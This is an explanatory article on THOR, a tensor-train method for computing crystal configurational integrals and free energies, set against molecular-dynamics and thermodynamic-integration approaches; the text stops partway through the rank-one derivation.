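# THOR: Computing the Configurational Integrals of Crystals with Tensor Networks

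## What is a configurational integral, and why is it hard to compute?

THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation) is a set of numerical methods from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of New Mexico. Its best-known result is a way to compute the configurational integral of a crystal. This integral is a sum over all possible positions of all the atoms, with each arrangement weighted by how probable it is at a given temperature. It determines the crystal's pressure, its energy and the conditions under which it turns into a different crystal. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, 2025) computes the integral for copper, argon and tin by compressing the integrand into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays. Researchers usually simulate the atoms and take averages instead.

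### Energies, weights and the partition function

The calculation starts from an interatomic potential, a rule that takes the positions of all the atoms and returns the potential energy U. The simplest potentials add up one term for each pair of atoms, which depends only on the distance between them. Metals need more than pair terms. In the embedded-atom form, each atom also contributes an energy that depends on the electron density its neighbours create at its position. Machine-learning potentials replace these formulas with a flexible function, often a neural network, fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations. Such a potential matches the accuracy of those calculations with several orders of magnitude less computation, according to the review *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* (2026).

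Atoms at a temperature T do not stay in the arrangement of lowest energy. They vibrate, and the probability of finding them in a particular arrangement is proportional to its Boltzmann factor, exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so an arrangement that costs 0.1 eV more than another is roughly 50 times less likely. The configurational integral Z adds up these factors over all positions:

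Z = ∫ exp(−U(q)/kT) dq

Here q stands for the full list of coordinates. Each of the N atoms has three, so the integral has 3N dimensions.

Z is the difficult part of a larger quantity, the partition function Q, which also accounts for how fast the atoms move:

Q = Z / (N! Λ³ᴺ), with Λ = h/√(2πmkT)

The kinetic energy is a simple function of the momenta and does not depend on the atoms' positions, so the integral over the momenta has a closed form. It contributes one factor of 1/Λ per coordinate, where Λ is the thermal wavelength of an atom of mass m and h is Planck's constant. The N! corrects for treating identical atoms as distinguishable. In a crystal, N atoms can occupy N lattice sites in N! equivalent ways, so one can integrate over a single assignment of atoms to sites and drop the N! (Vega, Sanz and colleagues, 2009, *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation*).

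### What the logarithm of Z gives

The free energy is F = −kT ln Q. With β as shorthand for 1/kT and V for the volume, the other quantities follow:

- internal energy: E = 3N/(2β) − ∂ln Z/∂β
- pressure: P = (1/β) ∂ln Z/∂V
- Gibbs free energy: G = F + PV

The energy formula adds the average kinetic energy, 3N/(2β), to the average potential energy, −∂ln Z/∂β. The second term is the average potential energy because differentiating Z with respect to β brings a factor of −U into the integrand, so −∂ln Z/∂β equals the integral of U times its Boltzmann factor, divided by Z. The pressure is the rate at which the free energy falls as the crystal expands. Truong and colleagues compute these derivatives by evaluating Z at two nearby temperatures or volumes and dividing the change in ln Z by the step. They shrink the step until the result stops changing.

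At a given temperature and pressure, the phase with the lowest G per atom is stable, and a phase boundary lies where two phases have equal G. Both phases of an element contain the same atoms at the same temperature, so Λ and N! contribute equally to each and cancel. Truong and colleagues could therefore use −kT ln Z in place of F to locate the transition between two forms of tin.

One crystal has a Z that anyone can write down, and it turns up again below. Suppose a spring of stiffness κ ties each atom to its own site and the atoms otherwise ignore each other. Physicists call this an Einstein crystal. If U₀ is the energy with every atom at rest on its site, the integral splits into 3N separate bell curves, and

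Z = exp(−βU₀) (2πkT/κ)^(3N/2)

The formulas above then give E = U₀ + 3NkT and P = −dU₀/dV − (3NkT/2) d ln κ/dV. The second term in P is the thermal pressure, which comes entirely from the springs stiffening as the crystal shrinks. In a real crystal, the atoms interact and the energy is not exactly quadratic in their displacements, so no such closed form exists.

### The curse of dimensionality

The standard way to integrate a function numerically is to evaluate it on a grid and take a weighted sum of the values. In one dimension, 100 points are usually enough. With d dimensions and n points along each, the grid has nᵈ points. This exponential growth with dimension is called the curse of dimensionality. Truong and colleagues give the example of 100 dimensions with 100 points along each. The grid has 10²⁰⁰ points, and a teraflop computer, which performs 10¹² operations per second, would need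 at least 2×10¹⁸⁸ seconds to process them, or about 4.6×10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe.

A hundred dimensions describe only 33 atoms. Even a coarse grid with ten points per coordinate requires 10³ᴺ evaluations, as Alexandrov and Petsev (2026) point out in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*. For a 128-atom cell like one of theirs, that is 10³⁸⁴ evaluations. At 100 points per dimension, a computer a million times faster could handle only three more dimensions in the same time, which is one more atom.

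Nearly all of those grid points would add almost nothing to Z. In a dense solid, moving atoms far from their sites pushes some of them into their neighbours, which raises the energy sharply and brings the Boltzmann factor close to zero. Almost all of Z therefore comes from a tiny region in which every atom is near its site.

### Sampling in place of integrating

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues ran into this problem at Los Alamos. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953), they judged it "evidently impractical" to compute an integral over several hundred dimensions by the usual numerical methods. Scattering the particles at random and weighting each arrangement by its Boltzmann factor also fails, for the reason just given. They instead generated arrangements with probability proportional to the Boltzmann factor and weighted them all equally.

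The Monte Carlo method of Metropolis and colleagues moves one particle by a small random amount and computes the change in energy, ΔE. If the energy falls, the method keeps the move. If it rises, the method keeps the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise puts the particle back and counts the old arrangement again. After many repetitions, arrangements appear in proportion to their thermal probabilities, and the average of any property over them approaches its thermal average. Metropolis and colleagues applied the method to 224 hard discs in a plane. One cycle, in which each disc gets one attempted move, took about three minutes on their laboratory's MANIAC computer. Each point on the pressure curve took four to five hours, with an average error of about 3 percent.

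Molecular dynamics (MD) obtains the same averages by simulating how the atoms move. The program computes the force on each atom from the slope of U, advances all the atoms by a time step of around a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) according to Newton's laws, and repeats. A thermostat, an extra term in the equations of motion, holds the temperature steady. The program takes the averages over the resulting trajectory.

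Either method gives the energy and the pressure directly, because each is an average of a quantity that has a definite value in every arrangement of the atoms. For the energy, that quantity is U. For the pressure, it is the virial, a sum built from the forces and distances between atoms. Alexandrov and Petsev prove in the supplement to their paper that the virial pressure of an MD program and the volume derivative of ln Z are the same quantity. If the two calculations disagree by more than the sampling noise, the difference comes from an approximation error.

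Free energy is harder to obtain by sampling than a thermal average because it depends on the value of Z itself. A thermal average is a ratio of two integrals with Z in the denominator, and sampling estimates this ratio without computing Z. The Metropolis algorithm uses only the energy difference between two arrangements, so a long simulation can determine the average energy very precisely and still leave Z unknown.

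Sampling the thermal average of exp(+U/kT) is not a practical way to find Z, even though that average equals Vᴺ/Z exactly. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, lists this approach among methods that seem reasonable but are not. The Boltzmann factor and its inverse multiply to one, so every region of the space of arrangements contributes to the average in proportion to its volume. Almost all of that volume consists of arrangements in which atoms overlap, and a simulation will essentially never produce one.

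### Thermodynamic integration

Sampling can, however, measure a difference in free energy between two systems. Take a system with potential U₀ whose free energy is known and the system of interest with potential U₁, and blend them: U(λ) = (1 − λ)U₀ + λU₁. Differentiating the free energy with respect to λ gives the average of U₁ − U₀, which has a definite value in each arrangement and so is something a simulation can supply. Adding up along the path gives

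F₁ − F₀ = ∫₀¹ ⟨U₁ − U₀⟩ dλ

where the angle brackets stand for the average from a simulation that runs with the blended potential at λ. This is thermodynamic integration. The price of the difference is a whole chain of simulations, most of them of systems that do not exist.

For solids the known system is usually the Einstein crystal, a choice that Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd introduced in 1984. Vega and colleagues, who describe it as the standard method for solids, break the calculation into four steps:

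1. Write down the free energy of an Einstein crystal whose centre of mass is fixed.
2. Switch on the real interactions while the springs stay attached, and compute the change.
3. Turn the springs off gradually, with a simulation at each of several spring strengths.
4. Release the centre of mass and add the correction, which has a closed form.

Fixing the centre of mass keeps the whole crystal from drifting away from its reference sites once the springs are nearly gone. That drift would give the integrand a sharp peak that is hard to integrate. Yuan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), whose software package *dpti* automates these calculations for machine-learning potentials, recommend choosing the spring stiffness so that atoms in the Einstein crystal move roughly as far from their sites as atoms in the real crystal do.

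Once a phase's absolute free energy G is known at one temperature and pressure, ordinary simulations can be used to calculate it at others. The average enthalpy (energy plus PV) determines how G changes with temperature, and the average volume determines how it changes with pressure. Doing the same for a second phase gives the transition point, where the two values of G cross.

A faster variant changes λ from 0 to 1 during a single run and records the work done. Because the change happens at finite speed, some of that work is lost as heat. Changing λ back to 0 loses about the same amount if the change is slow enough, so half the difference between the forward and backward work gives the free energy. Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2021) built this method into the program Calphy, described in *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations*. The THOR paper uses Calphy's results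 for tin as its reference.

### What sampling costs and where it goes wrong

The computing time depends heavily on the potential and on how many conditions one wants. Alexandrov and Petsev ran a full set of simulations for a nickel–aluminium alloy, with 65,536 atoms, ten steps along the Frenkel–Ladd path, and further runs at five temperatures. With a fast embedded-atom potential, this took two hours on 64 processor cores, or about 129 core hours. For a machine-learning potential that covers much of the periodic table, *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials* (Nam, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single free energy from MD takes around 10⁴ seconds, close to three hours. The Los Alamos National Laboratory press release on THOR, *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025), says such calculations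 often need weeks of supercomputer time. A large phase diagram with a slow potential may well need that long, but a single free energy of a simple crystal does not.

The quasi-harmonic approximation is a faster alternative that requires no sampling. It treats the crystal as a network of coupled springs whose stiffness depends only on the volume, and it takes about 100 seconds by the same estimate from Nam and colleagues. Apart from this volume dependence, it ignores anharmonic motion, the part of the vibration that does not behave like springs, and it fails for crystals that are stable only because of thermal motion.

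Small errors in free energy matter because competing phases often have nearly the same free energy. The slope of G with temperature is minus the entropy, so if two phases differ in entropy by 0.5k per atom, an error of 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom in their free energy difference shifts the computed transition temperature by about 23 K.

Such errors have several sources. Each average carries statistical noise, and replacing the integral over λ with a handful of points adds an integration error. The path must also be reversible. Yuan and colleagues note that this can fail if the blended system undergoes a phase transition along the way, or if it gets stuck in some arrangement so that the result depends on its history. They also note that machine-learning potentials can become unreliable when an intermediate stage strays too far from the arrangements in the training data.

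Accuracy also depends on the size of the simulated crystal. According to *Finite-size corrections to the free energies of crystalline solids*, when the centre of mass is fixed, the leading error per atom shrinks as ln N/N, where N is the number of atoms. Once that is corrected, the remaining error shrinks as 1/N. For iron at 1000 K, Menon and colleagues found that 3,000 atoms were enough for an accuracy of 0.01 meV per atom, and that switching over 50 picoseconds gave a precision of 0.1 meV per atom. But sampling can also produce errors that are easy to miss. Two of Alexandrov and Petsev's integration chains for the same 128-atom cell initially gave results 15 meV apart, or about 0.12 meV per atom. They repeated the procedure on a harmonic crystal with a known answer and traced the gap to a thermostat option that zeroes the total momentum and to the use of a fixed trajectory length.

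### Classical atoms and a supplied potential

Z as defined here is classical, meaning that it treats atoms as points with definite positions. Planck's constant appears in Λ, but Frenkel shows that at a given temperature it only shifts the chemical potential (the free energy per particle) by the same constant in every phase, so it doesn't affect where phase transitions occur. The classical integral does leave out the quantum behaviour of vibrations at low temperatures. The Einstein crystal above has energy U₀ + 3NkT and therefore a heat capacity of 3Nk at every temperature, while the heat capacity of a real crystal falls to zero as it approaches absolute zero. Classical MD has the same defect, so it wouldn't show up in a comparison between THOR and MD.

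The same goes for the potential, which both methods take as given. Frenkel argues that a force field (another name for an interatomic potential) is always approximate, even when the forces come from a quantum calculation during the run. Broad machine-learning potentials learn mostly from databases of relaxed structures at zero temperature, so *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* warns that thermally displaced arrangements are underrepresented and that free-energy differences between competing crystal structures may be inaccurate. Errors in the potential carry over to the computed thermodynamic properties. For example, Nam and colleagues' model overestimates the volume of the mineral forsterite because the quantum-mechanical method used to generate its training data does too. An exact value of Z would not have corrected this, and agreement between THOR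 and an MD run with the same potential is evidence only about the integration.

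## How does a tensor train turn one huge integral into many small sums?

An integral over many variables is easy when the integrand is a product of functions of one variable each. Take f(x, y) = g(x)h(y). While x varies, h(y) stays constant and can move outside the integral over x, so

∫∫ g(x)h(y) dx dy = ∫ g(x) dx × ∫ h(y) dy

The same holds for any number of variables. A cell of 256 atoms has 768 coordinates. With 20 grid points per coordinate, the full grid has about 10⁹⁹⁹ points, but a product of one-coordinate functions requires only 768 × 20 = 15,360 function values. The Boltzmann factor of the Einstein crystal is such a product because the crystal's energy is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

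Most functions do not separate so cleanly, but many are sums of products. For example, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so four single integrals replace the double one. But with many variables, there can be too many products to write out. The cosine of a sum of 768 variables expands into 2⁷⁶⁷ products, or about 8×10²³⁰.

Matrix multiplication avoids the expansion. Let M(x) be the 2×2 matrix that rotates a plane by the angle x, with rows (cos x, −sin x) and (sin x, cos x). Rotating by y and then by x is the same as rotating by x + y, so M(x)M(y) = M(x + y). The cosine of a sum of 768 variables is therefore the top-left entry of a product of 768 small matrices, each depending on one variable, and a tensor train has the same structure.

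### Cores, links and ranks

Put n grid points on each of the d coordinates and tabulate the function at every combination. The result is an array with d indices, F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d), where i₁ picks the grid point for the first coordinate, i₂ the one for the second, and so on. In this field, "tensor" means just such an array. The tensor-train (TT) format writes each entry as a product of matrices:

F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) ⋯ G_d(i_d)

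Each coordinate has its own set of n matrices, one per grid point, and the index selects which one enters the product. The n matrices stack into a three-index array called a core. The matrices in the first core are single rows and those in the last are single columns, so the whole product is one number. The matrices in one core must have as many columns as those in the next have rows, and this number is the rank of the link between the two cores. Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, took the name "tensor train" from the usual diagram, in which the cores look like carriages and the shared indices like couplings.

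If every rank is one, the matrices are single numbers and the function is a product of one-variable functions. The 256-atom cell then takes 15,360 stored numbers. At rank two, the two end cores hold 40 numbers each and the other 766 hold 80 each, for a total of 61,360. Storage grows with the square of the rank and linearly with the number of coordinates. Rank 100 takes about 153 million numbers, which fit in a laptop's memory.

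The smallest possible rank of a link is the rank of a matrix called an unfolding of the tensor. This matrix contains the tensor's entries, with one row for each setting of the coordinates to the left of the link and one column for each setting of the coordinates to the right. Its rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. Oseledets proves that a train exists in which every link has the rank of its unfolding. Low ranks therefore mean that the coordinates on the two sides of each link depend on each other only in a simple way. Reordering the coordinates changes which ones are on each side of a link and can change the ranks.

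An older format writes the tensor as a sum of r products. Finding the smallest r is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and a best approximation with a given r may not exist. Tensor trains avoid both problems. Oseledets builds a train with a sequence of singular value decompositions (SVDs), each of which splits a matrix into column-times-row products ordered by size. Keeping only the largest products at each step gives a train whose error is at most √(d−1) times the smallest possible for those ranks, a factor of about 28 for 768 coordinates. But the procedure starts from the complete tensor, so it is infeasible for a crystal.

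### The integration rule

Applying a quadrature rule (a weighted sum over grid points) to every coordinate gives

Z ≈ Σ … Σ w(i₁) w(i₂) ⋯ w(i_d) F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d)

with one sum per coordinate and about 10⁹⁹⁹ terms in the example. Now substitute the train for F. The index i₁ appears only in w(i₁) and G₁(i₁), the index i₂ only in w(i₂) and G₂(i₂), and so on. Each sum can therefore move inside the product and act on its own core:

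Z ≈ B₁ B₂ ⋯ B_d, where B_k = Σ w(i) G_k(i)

Each B_k is a small matrix, the weighted sum of the n matrices in its core. Truong and colleagues describe this as reducing the 3N-dimensional integral to 3N one-dimensional sums. For the 256-atom cell at rank two, the weighted sums take 61,360 multiplications, and multiplying the resulting matrices together from left to right takes another 3,066.

For example, we can integrate cos(x + y + z) with each variable running from 0 to π/2. Both cos and sin integrate to 1 over that range, so B₁ is the row (1, −1), B₂ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and B₃ is the column (1, 1). Multiplying B₁ by B₂ gives (0, −2), and multiplying that by B₃ gives −2, the exact value of the integral.

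Both the quadrature and the tensor train introduce errors. *Tensor-Train Numerical Integration of Multivariate Functions with Singularities* (Vysotsky, Smirnov and Tyrtyshnikov, 2021) bounds the total error for an integral over a d-dimensional unit cube. If each one-dimensional quadrature is accurate to ε₁ and the train differs from the true tensor by ε₂ (the square root of the sum of squared differences), the integral is off by at most dε₁ + ε₂. The quadrature errors therefore add across dimensions rather than multiply.

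For free energies, the relative error of Z matters more, because F depends on ln Z. At rank one, ln Z is a sum of 3N logarithms. If every one-dimensional sum were 0.1 percent too large, the free energy would shift by 0.003kT per atom, or about 0.08 meV at 300 K. That is small even compared with the free-energy differences that determine phase boundaries. A finer grid would reduce this error with little extra computation, but making the tensor train accurate is harder.

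### Rebuilding a matrix from a few rows and columns

The integration rule is useful only if the train can be built without computing most of the tensor. The method for this comes from a fact about matrices. Choose r columns and r rows of a matrix A. Let C be the matrix of chosen columns, R the matrix of chosen rows, and S the r×r block where they cross. Then

A ≈ C S⁻¹ R

This is called the skeleton or cross approximation, or CUR, where U is the inverse of S. It always reproduces the chosen rows and columns, and it reproduces the whole matrix if A has rank r and S has an inverse. For example, a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank two has a million entries, and 3,996 of them are enough to recover the rest.

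In a small example with r = 1, the cross is one row and one column, and the entry where they meet is the pivot.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the 8 as the pivot, the cross approximates each entry by multiplying the number from column 1 in the same row by the number from row 2 in the same column, then dividing by 8. For the top-right corner, this gives 4 × 2 / 8 = 1, which is correct. The cross uses five entries and gets three of the other four right. The exception is the bottom-right corner, where it gives 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5 instead of 1.

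A poor pivot gives a much worse approximation. Choosing the 1 in the bottom-right corner approximates the 8 as 2 × 2 / 1 = 4, and three other entries are also wrong.

### Choosing the pivots

The usual rule, called maximum volume, is to choose the rows and columns for which the determinant of S is largest in absolute value. For r = 1, this means choosing the largest entry. Vysotsky and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with this choice, no entry of the approximation is off by more than (r + 1) times the first singular value that a rank-r approximation leaves out. In the example, that singular value is about 0.475, so the bound is about 0.95, and the actual error is 0.5.

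For larger r, the search is hard. A 100×100 matrix has about 5.7×10¹⁵ blocks with five rows and five columns, and finding the one with the largest determinant is an NP-hard problem. Programs therefore use a block that is good enough. One approach keeps the columns fixed and swaps rows as long as the swaps increase the determinant, then does the same for the columns with the rows fixed. Another starts with a single pivot and adds one at a time.

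When pivots are added one at a time, the next one should be the entry where the current approximation is worst. *Tensor network compression for high dimensional integration* (Parcollet, 2022) explains why this follows the maximum-volume rule. Adding a pivot multiplies the determinant of S by the error at that entry, so the largest error gives the largest new determinant. In the 3×3 example, the approximation is wrong only in the bottom-right corner, where it is off by 0.5. With that entry as the second pivot, S has rows (8, 2) and (2, 1), and its determinant is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The approximation is now exact because the matrix has rank two.

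Finding the entry with the largest error would still require checking every entry. Dolgov and Savostyanov (2019), in *Parallel cross interpolation for high–precision calculation of high–dimensional integrals*, instead use rook pivoting, named after the chess piece. The search starts at the entry with the largest error among a few chosen at random, moves to the largest error in that column, then to the largest in that row, and continues until it reaches an entry whose error is the largest in both its row and its column. In the example, with no pivots chosen yet, a search from the bottom-right corner moves up to the 2, then left to the 8, and stops. Dolgov and Savostyanov say the method is heuristic and cannot guarantee its accuracy, because it never evaluates most of the matrix.

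Low rank guarantees that good pivots exist, but such a search can miss them. For example, a 1,000×1,000 matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, and a cross through that entry would reproduce it perfectly. But a search that starts in a random column finds only zeros 99.9 percent of the time, with nothing to indicate that it should continue. A crystal's Boltzmann factor is close to zero almost everywhere, so THOR uses the known lattice positions to help place its pivots instead of searching blindly.

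### From matrices to TT-cross

TT-cross applies the cross approximation to one unfolding after another. In the version of Vysotsky and colleagues, a pass from left to right goes as follows:

1. Arrange the tensor as a matrix with the n values of i₁ as rows and the settings of all the other coordinates as columns. Consider only a small random selection of columns.
2. Choose r of these columns and r rows by the pivot search. Each column is a fibre, the line of entries obtained by varying i₁ and fixing everything else. The chosen fibres, multiplied by S⁻¹, form the first core.
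3. Keep the r chosen values of i₁ and combine them with all n values of i₂. This gives a new matrix with rn rows, whose columns are settings of the third coordinate onwards. Choose r rows and r columns again to get the second core.
4. Continue to the last coordinate.

The program then goes back from right to left, using the settings it has just found and some random ones as candidates. It repeats the passes until two successive trains agree to within a tolerance. It can compute the difference between two trains from their cores, without expanding either. However, this test compares one approximation with another, so if every pass misses the same peak, the trains will agree and both will be wrong. Parcollet therefore also searches in various directions for points where the train and the true function differ most.

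Truong and colleagues write the inverses as separate matrices between the cores instead of multiplying them into the cores, which does not change the result. At rank one, each inverse is a division by the value at the pivot, and all 768 fibres of the 256-atom cell pass through the same entry. The fibres therefore contain 768 × 19 + 1 = 14,593 different entries, each requiring one evaluation of the crystal's energy.

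How much accuracy does the method lose by using crosses? In *Quasioptimality of maximum–volume cross interpolation of tensors* (2013), Savostyanov proves that with maximum-volume pivots, and if the errors are small enough to begin with, the largest error is at most

(2r + κr + 1)^⌈log₂ d⌉ × (r + 1)²

times that of the best train of the same rank. Here κ measures how close the pivot blocks are to having no inverse, and the brackets around log₂ d mean rounding up. Because d enters only through its logarithm, the factor need not grow exponentially with dimension. Osinskii, in *Tensor trains approximation estimates in the Chebyshev norm*, later removed the dependence on κ and obtained a factor that grows as a fixed power of d when the rank is fixed.

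These theorems explain why the approach can work in high dimensions, but they are little help in estimating the error of a particular calculation. For 768 coordinates and rank one, κ equals 1 and Savostyanov's factor is 4¹¹, or about 4 million. Real errors are usually far smaller than a worst-case bound, and one has to measure them by comparing the result with something else.

### When the ranks stay low

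Not every function has a compact tensor train. A tensor with random entries almost always has full-rank unfoldings, so its train is no smaller than the exponentially large table of entries. Adding even a little noise to a simple function destroys its exact low rank, although a good low-rank approximation still exists. A compact train is more likely when the function has structure, above all weak coupling between its variables.

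The Gaussian, or bell curve in many variables, is the best-understood case and a useful first model for crystals, because the Boltzmann factor of atoms joined by ideal springs is a Gaussian. If the variables are independent, the Gaussian is a product of one-variable functions and has rank one. With two correlated variables, the exact rank is infinite, but each product in the expansion is a fixed fraction of the size of the one before. Mehler's formula gives a fraction of about 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5, so 11 products reproduce the function to one part in a million. At a correlation of 0.99, the fraction is 0.87, and the same accuracy takes 98 products.

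*Rank Bounds for Approximating Gaussian Densities in the Tensor-Train Format* (Rohrbach, Dolgov and colleagues, 2020) extends this to many variables. Its condition applies to the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For atoms on springs, this is the matrix of spring constants divided by kT. Each cut through the train picks out the block of this matrix that links coordinates on the left to coordinates on the right. If each block has only a few nonzero singular values, or if its singular values fall off quickly, the ranks grow slowly with the required accuracy and the number of variables. The bounds break down as the blocks become more complicated.

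A line of atoms with springs between neighbours meets the condition easily, since any cut goes through a single spring. In a three-dimensional crystal, the train still lists the atoms one after another, so a cut near the middle separates many interacting pairs. Low ranks then require couplings that are weak compared with the forces holding each atom in place, or whose effects are simple enough to express with only a few products.

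How well a tensor train approximates an integrand also depends on the choice of variables. Parcollet integrates sums of Feynman diagrams, which describe interacting quantum particles, over the times at which the particles interact. The integrand has a good low-rank approximation when the variables are the intervals between successive interactions. The ranks then did not grow with the number of variables, and the calculations reached 30 dimensions.

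### Tensor-train integration before THOR

Physicists used the tensor-train format long before it had that name. They call it a matrix product state and use it to describe the quantum state of many interacting particles. Numerical analysts rediscovered it in the late 2000s. Oseledets submitted *Tensor-Train Decomposition* in March 2009, but it did not appear until September 2011. By then, he and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov had published the cross method in *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* (2010).

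In the 2010 paper, Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov proved that a tensor with low TT ranks can be recovered exactly from a number of entries proportional to dnr². An earlier method by Espig, Grasedyck and Hackbusch also sampled crosses of fibres, but it relied on a minimisation that could fail even for a tensor of exactly low rank, according to Oseledets's summary, *Black box cross approximation for multidimensional arrays*. Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov also computed integrals with 100 to 4,000 dimensions to a relative accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁰. Vysotsky and colleagues credit them with the idea of integrating by tensor train but describe these first examples as a proof of concept on model functions.

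Dolgov and Savostyanov tested the method on harder integrals from the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. One of them has 1,023 dimensions, and other mathematicians had already computed its value to 1,000 digits by reducing it to a two-dimensional integral. TT-cross matched that value to more than 100 digits without using the reduction. For a related family of integrals that has no such shortcut, earlier work had stopped at seven dimensions and about five correct digits. Dolgov and Savostyanov reached 1,023 dimensions and 18 digits, though they could judge the accuracy of that result only by how the computed value converged.

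The error of TT-cross falls faster than that of random sampling. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 times as many function values for each further digit of accuracy. For the harder family of Ising integrals, the error of TT-cross fell roughly as the inverse seventh power of the number of function values, so each further digit took only about 1.4 times as many. The 18-digit result still took about four days on a supercomputer and a megawatt-hour of energy. Dolgov and Savostyanov estimate that quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its points more evenly than random sampling, would have needed 10¹³ years.

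The gain is smaller with fewer dimensions and modest accuracy. Vysotsky and colleagues computed a Feynman integral as a sum of 1,208 integrals in five or six dimensions. They compared the tensor train with Vegas, a standard Monte Carlo program, allowing each method a million function values. The tensor train's errors in the four coefficients of the result were about 2 to 24 times smaller. At Los Alamos, Vuchkov, Alexandrov and colleagues took up the same approach in *Challenging the Curse of Dimensionality in Multidimensional Numerical Integration*.

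The Ising results do not carry over directly to crystals. Dolgov and Savostyanov compared TT-cross with methods that spread their points over the whole domain, whereas crystal simulations use the Metropolis algorithm or molecular dynamics, which sample mainly where the Boltzmann factor is large. The Ising integrands were also smooth, and an adaptive search found good pivots without prior information about where to look, but the Boltzmann factor of a solid has almost all its weight in one narrow peak.

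## How does THOR find the narrow peak of a crystal's Boltzmann factor?

A crystal's Boltzmann factor is largest when every atom sits on its lattice site, and the crystal structure determines where those sites are. THOR therefore centres the integration grid on the lattice sites and uses the undisturbed crystal as the pivot, instead of searching for the peak. Symmetry then reduces the number of fibres from 3N to three, or to one if the crystal is cubic.

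### Why an adaptive search can miss the peak

In an Einstein crystal of 256 atoms, each of the 768 coordinates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √(kT/κ), the thermal width. If the grid extends five thermal widths to either side of each site, the Boltzmann factor at a random grid point is typically about 10⁻¹³⁹⁰ times its value at the peak. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5×10⁻³²⁴, so the computer stores a zero. Even with one or two coordinates at their best values, the result is still far below that limit, so a fibre in a random place contains only zeros.

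Adaptive versions of TT-cross mostly search near their existing pivots. *Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains* (2022) describes one that varies two neighbouring coordinates, takes the rest from existing pivots, and adds a point where the error has a local maximum. If the existing pivots lie in the flat region, so do all the points it tries. *Low-rank quantics tensor train representations of Feynman diagrams for multiorbital electron-phonon models* (2024) calls this the ergodicity problem and adds a global search from random starting points. Savostyanov mentions a remedy that needs less computation, which is to check the train on a random set of entries and restart if it is wrong, but for this crystal a train of all zeros would pass that check.

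Truong and colleagues point out that even a fibre that runs close to the peak may not resolve it unless the grid lines up with the energy minimum. In the Einstein crystal, a grid that misses each coordinate's minimum by a quarter of a thermal width has no entry larger than about 4×10⁻¹¹ times the peak value. They also say that standard TT-cross often produces trains with large errors or undesirably high ranks when applied to the Boltzmann factor.

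Alexandrov and Petsev later measured such a failure on a 54-atom cell of nickel–aluminium at 300 K. They started from random pivots, improved them with the maximum-volume rule, and used the atoms' x, y and z displacements as variables. At rank one, the integral was too small by a factor of more than 10³⁸, and the pressure was about 44 times the value from molecular dynamics. At ranks two to six, the integral was still too small by a factor of roughly 10³⁵, and the program could not compute a pressure. For the same alloy and in the same kind of coordinates, the 2025 method, which they call direct TT-cross, was off by only 6 to 7 percent in pressure at rank one. This suggests that the pivots caused most of the error.

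The failure is unusual. Núñez Fernández, Ritter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning tensor networks with tensor cross interpolation*, say that these algorithms will almost always find a tensor's low-rank approximation if one exists. Their software also lets users add their own pivots, which helps when they know something about the function that the search does not reveal.

Statisticians working with probability densities over many unknown parameters often do not know where the peak is, and *Deep composition of tensor-trains using squared inverse Rosenblatt transports* (2020) notes that the region of high probability can be hard to characterise. In *Scalable conditional deep inverse Rosenblatt transports using tensor-trains and gradient-based dimension reduction*, Cui, Dolgov and Zahm (2021) approach a sharp peak in stages. They build a tensor train for a simple, broad density and use it to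 change variables so that the next, sharper density is easier to represent. They repeat this until they reach the density they want. Truong and colleagues cite this work on the difficulty of sharp peaks but do not need the stages, because the crystal structure already gives the location of the peak.

### Centring the grid on the lattice

The method begins with four steps:

1. Build the crystal at the chosen density. For a cubic crystal, the structure and the lattice constant determine every site. Truong and colleagues generate the positions with the Atomic Simulation Environment, a Python library. For tin, they created the initial configurations with molecular dynamics runs at fixed volume.
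2. Give each coordinate an interval that is symmetric about its site, and place the grid points in it. With an odd number of evenly spaced points, the middle one falls exactly on the site.
3. Use the arrangement with every atom on its site as the pivot.
4. Move one coordinate of one atom through its grid points while everything else stays in place. Compute the energy at each point with the simulation program LAMMPS and convert it to a Boltzmann factor. This gives one fibre.

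In copper, argon and both forms of tin, the symmetry around each site leaves no direction for a net force to point, so the forces are zero when all the atoms are on their sites. But the forces are also zero at a saddle point of the energy, so the method also requires the crystal to be mechanically stable.

At rank one, the maximum-volume rule picks the largest entry of the tensor as the pivot, and the arrangement in step 3 provides that entry. Because the pivot is fixed in advance, the program needs no repeated passes or stopping test. But it also produces no estimate of its error, which is one reason Truong and colleagues compare their results with molecular dynamics.

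### The rank-one formula

Let F₀ = exp(−U₀/kT) be the Boltzmann factor at the pivot, and let j be the index of the central grid point. The fibre f_k(i) gives the Boltzmann factor when coordinate k is at grid point i and all the others are at j. Truong and colleagues derive the formula by removing one coordinate at a time.

First, unfold the tensor into a matrix whose rows correspond to i₁. A rank-one cross through the pivot gives

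F(i₁, i₂, …, i_3N) ≈ f₁(i₁) × (1/F₀) × F(j, i₂, …, i_3N)

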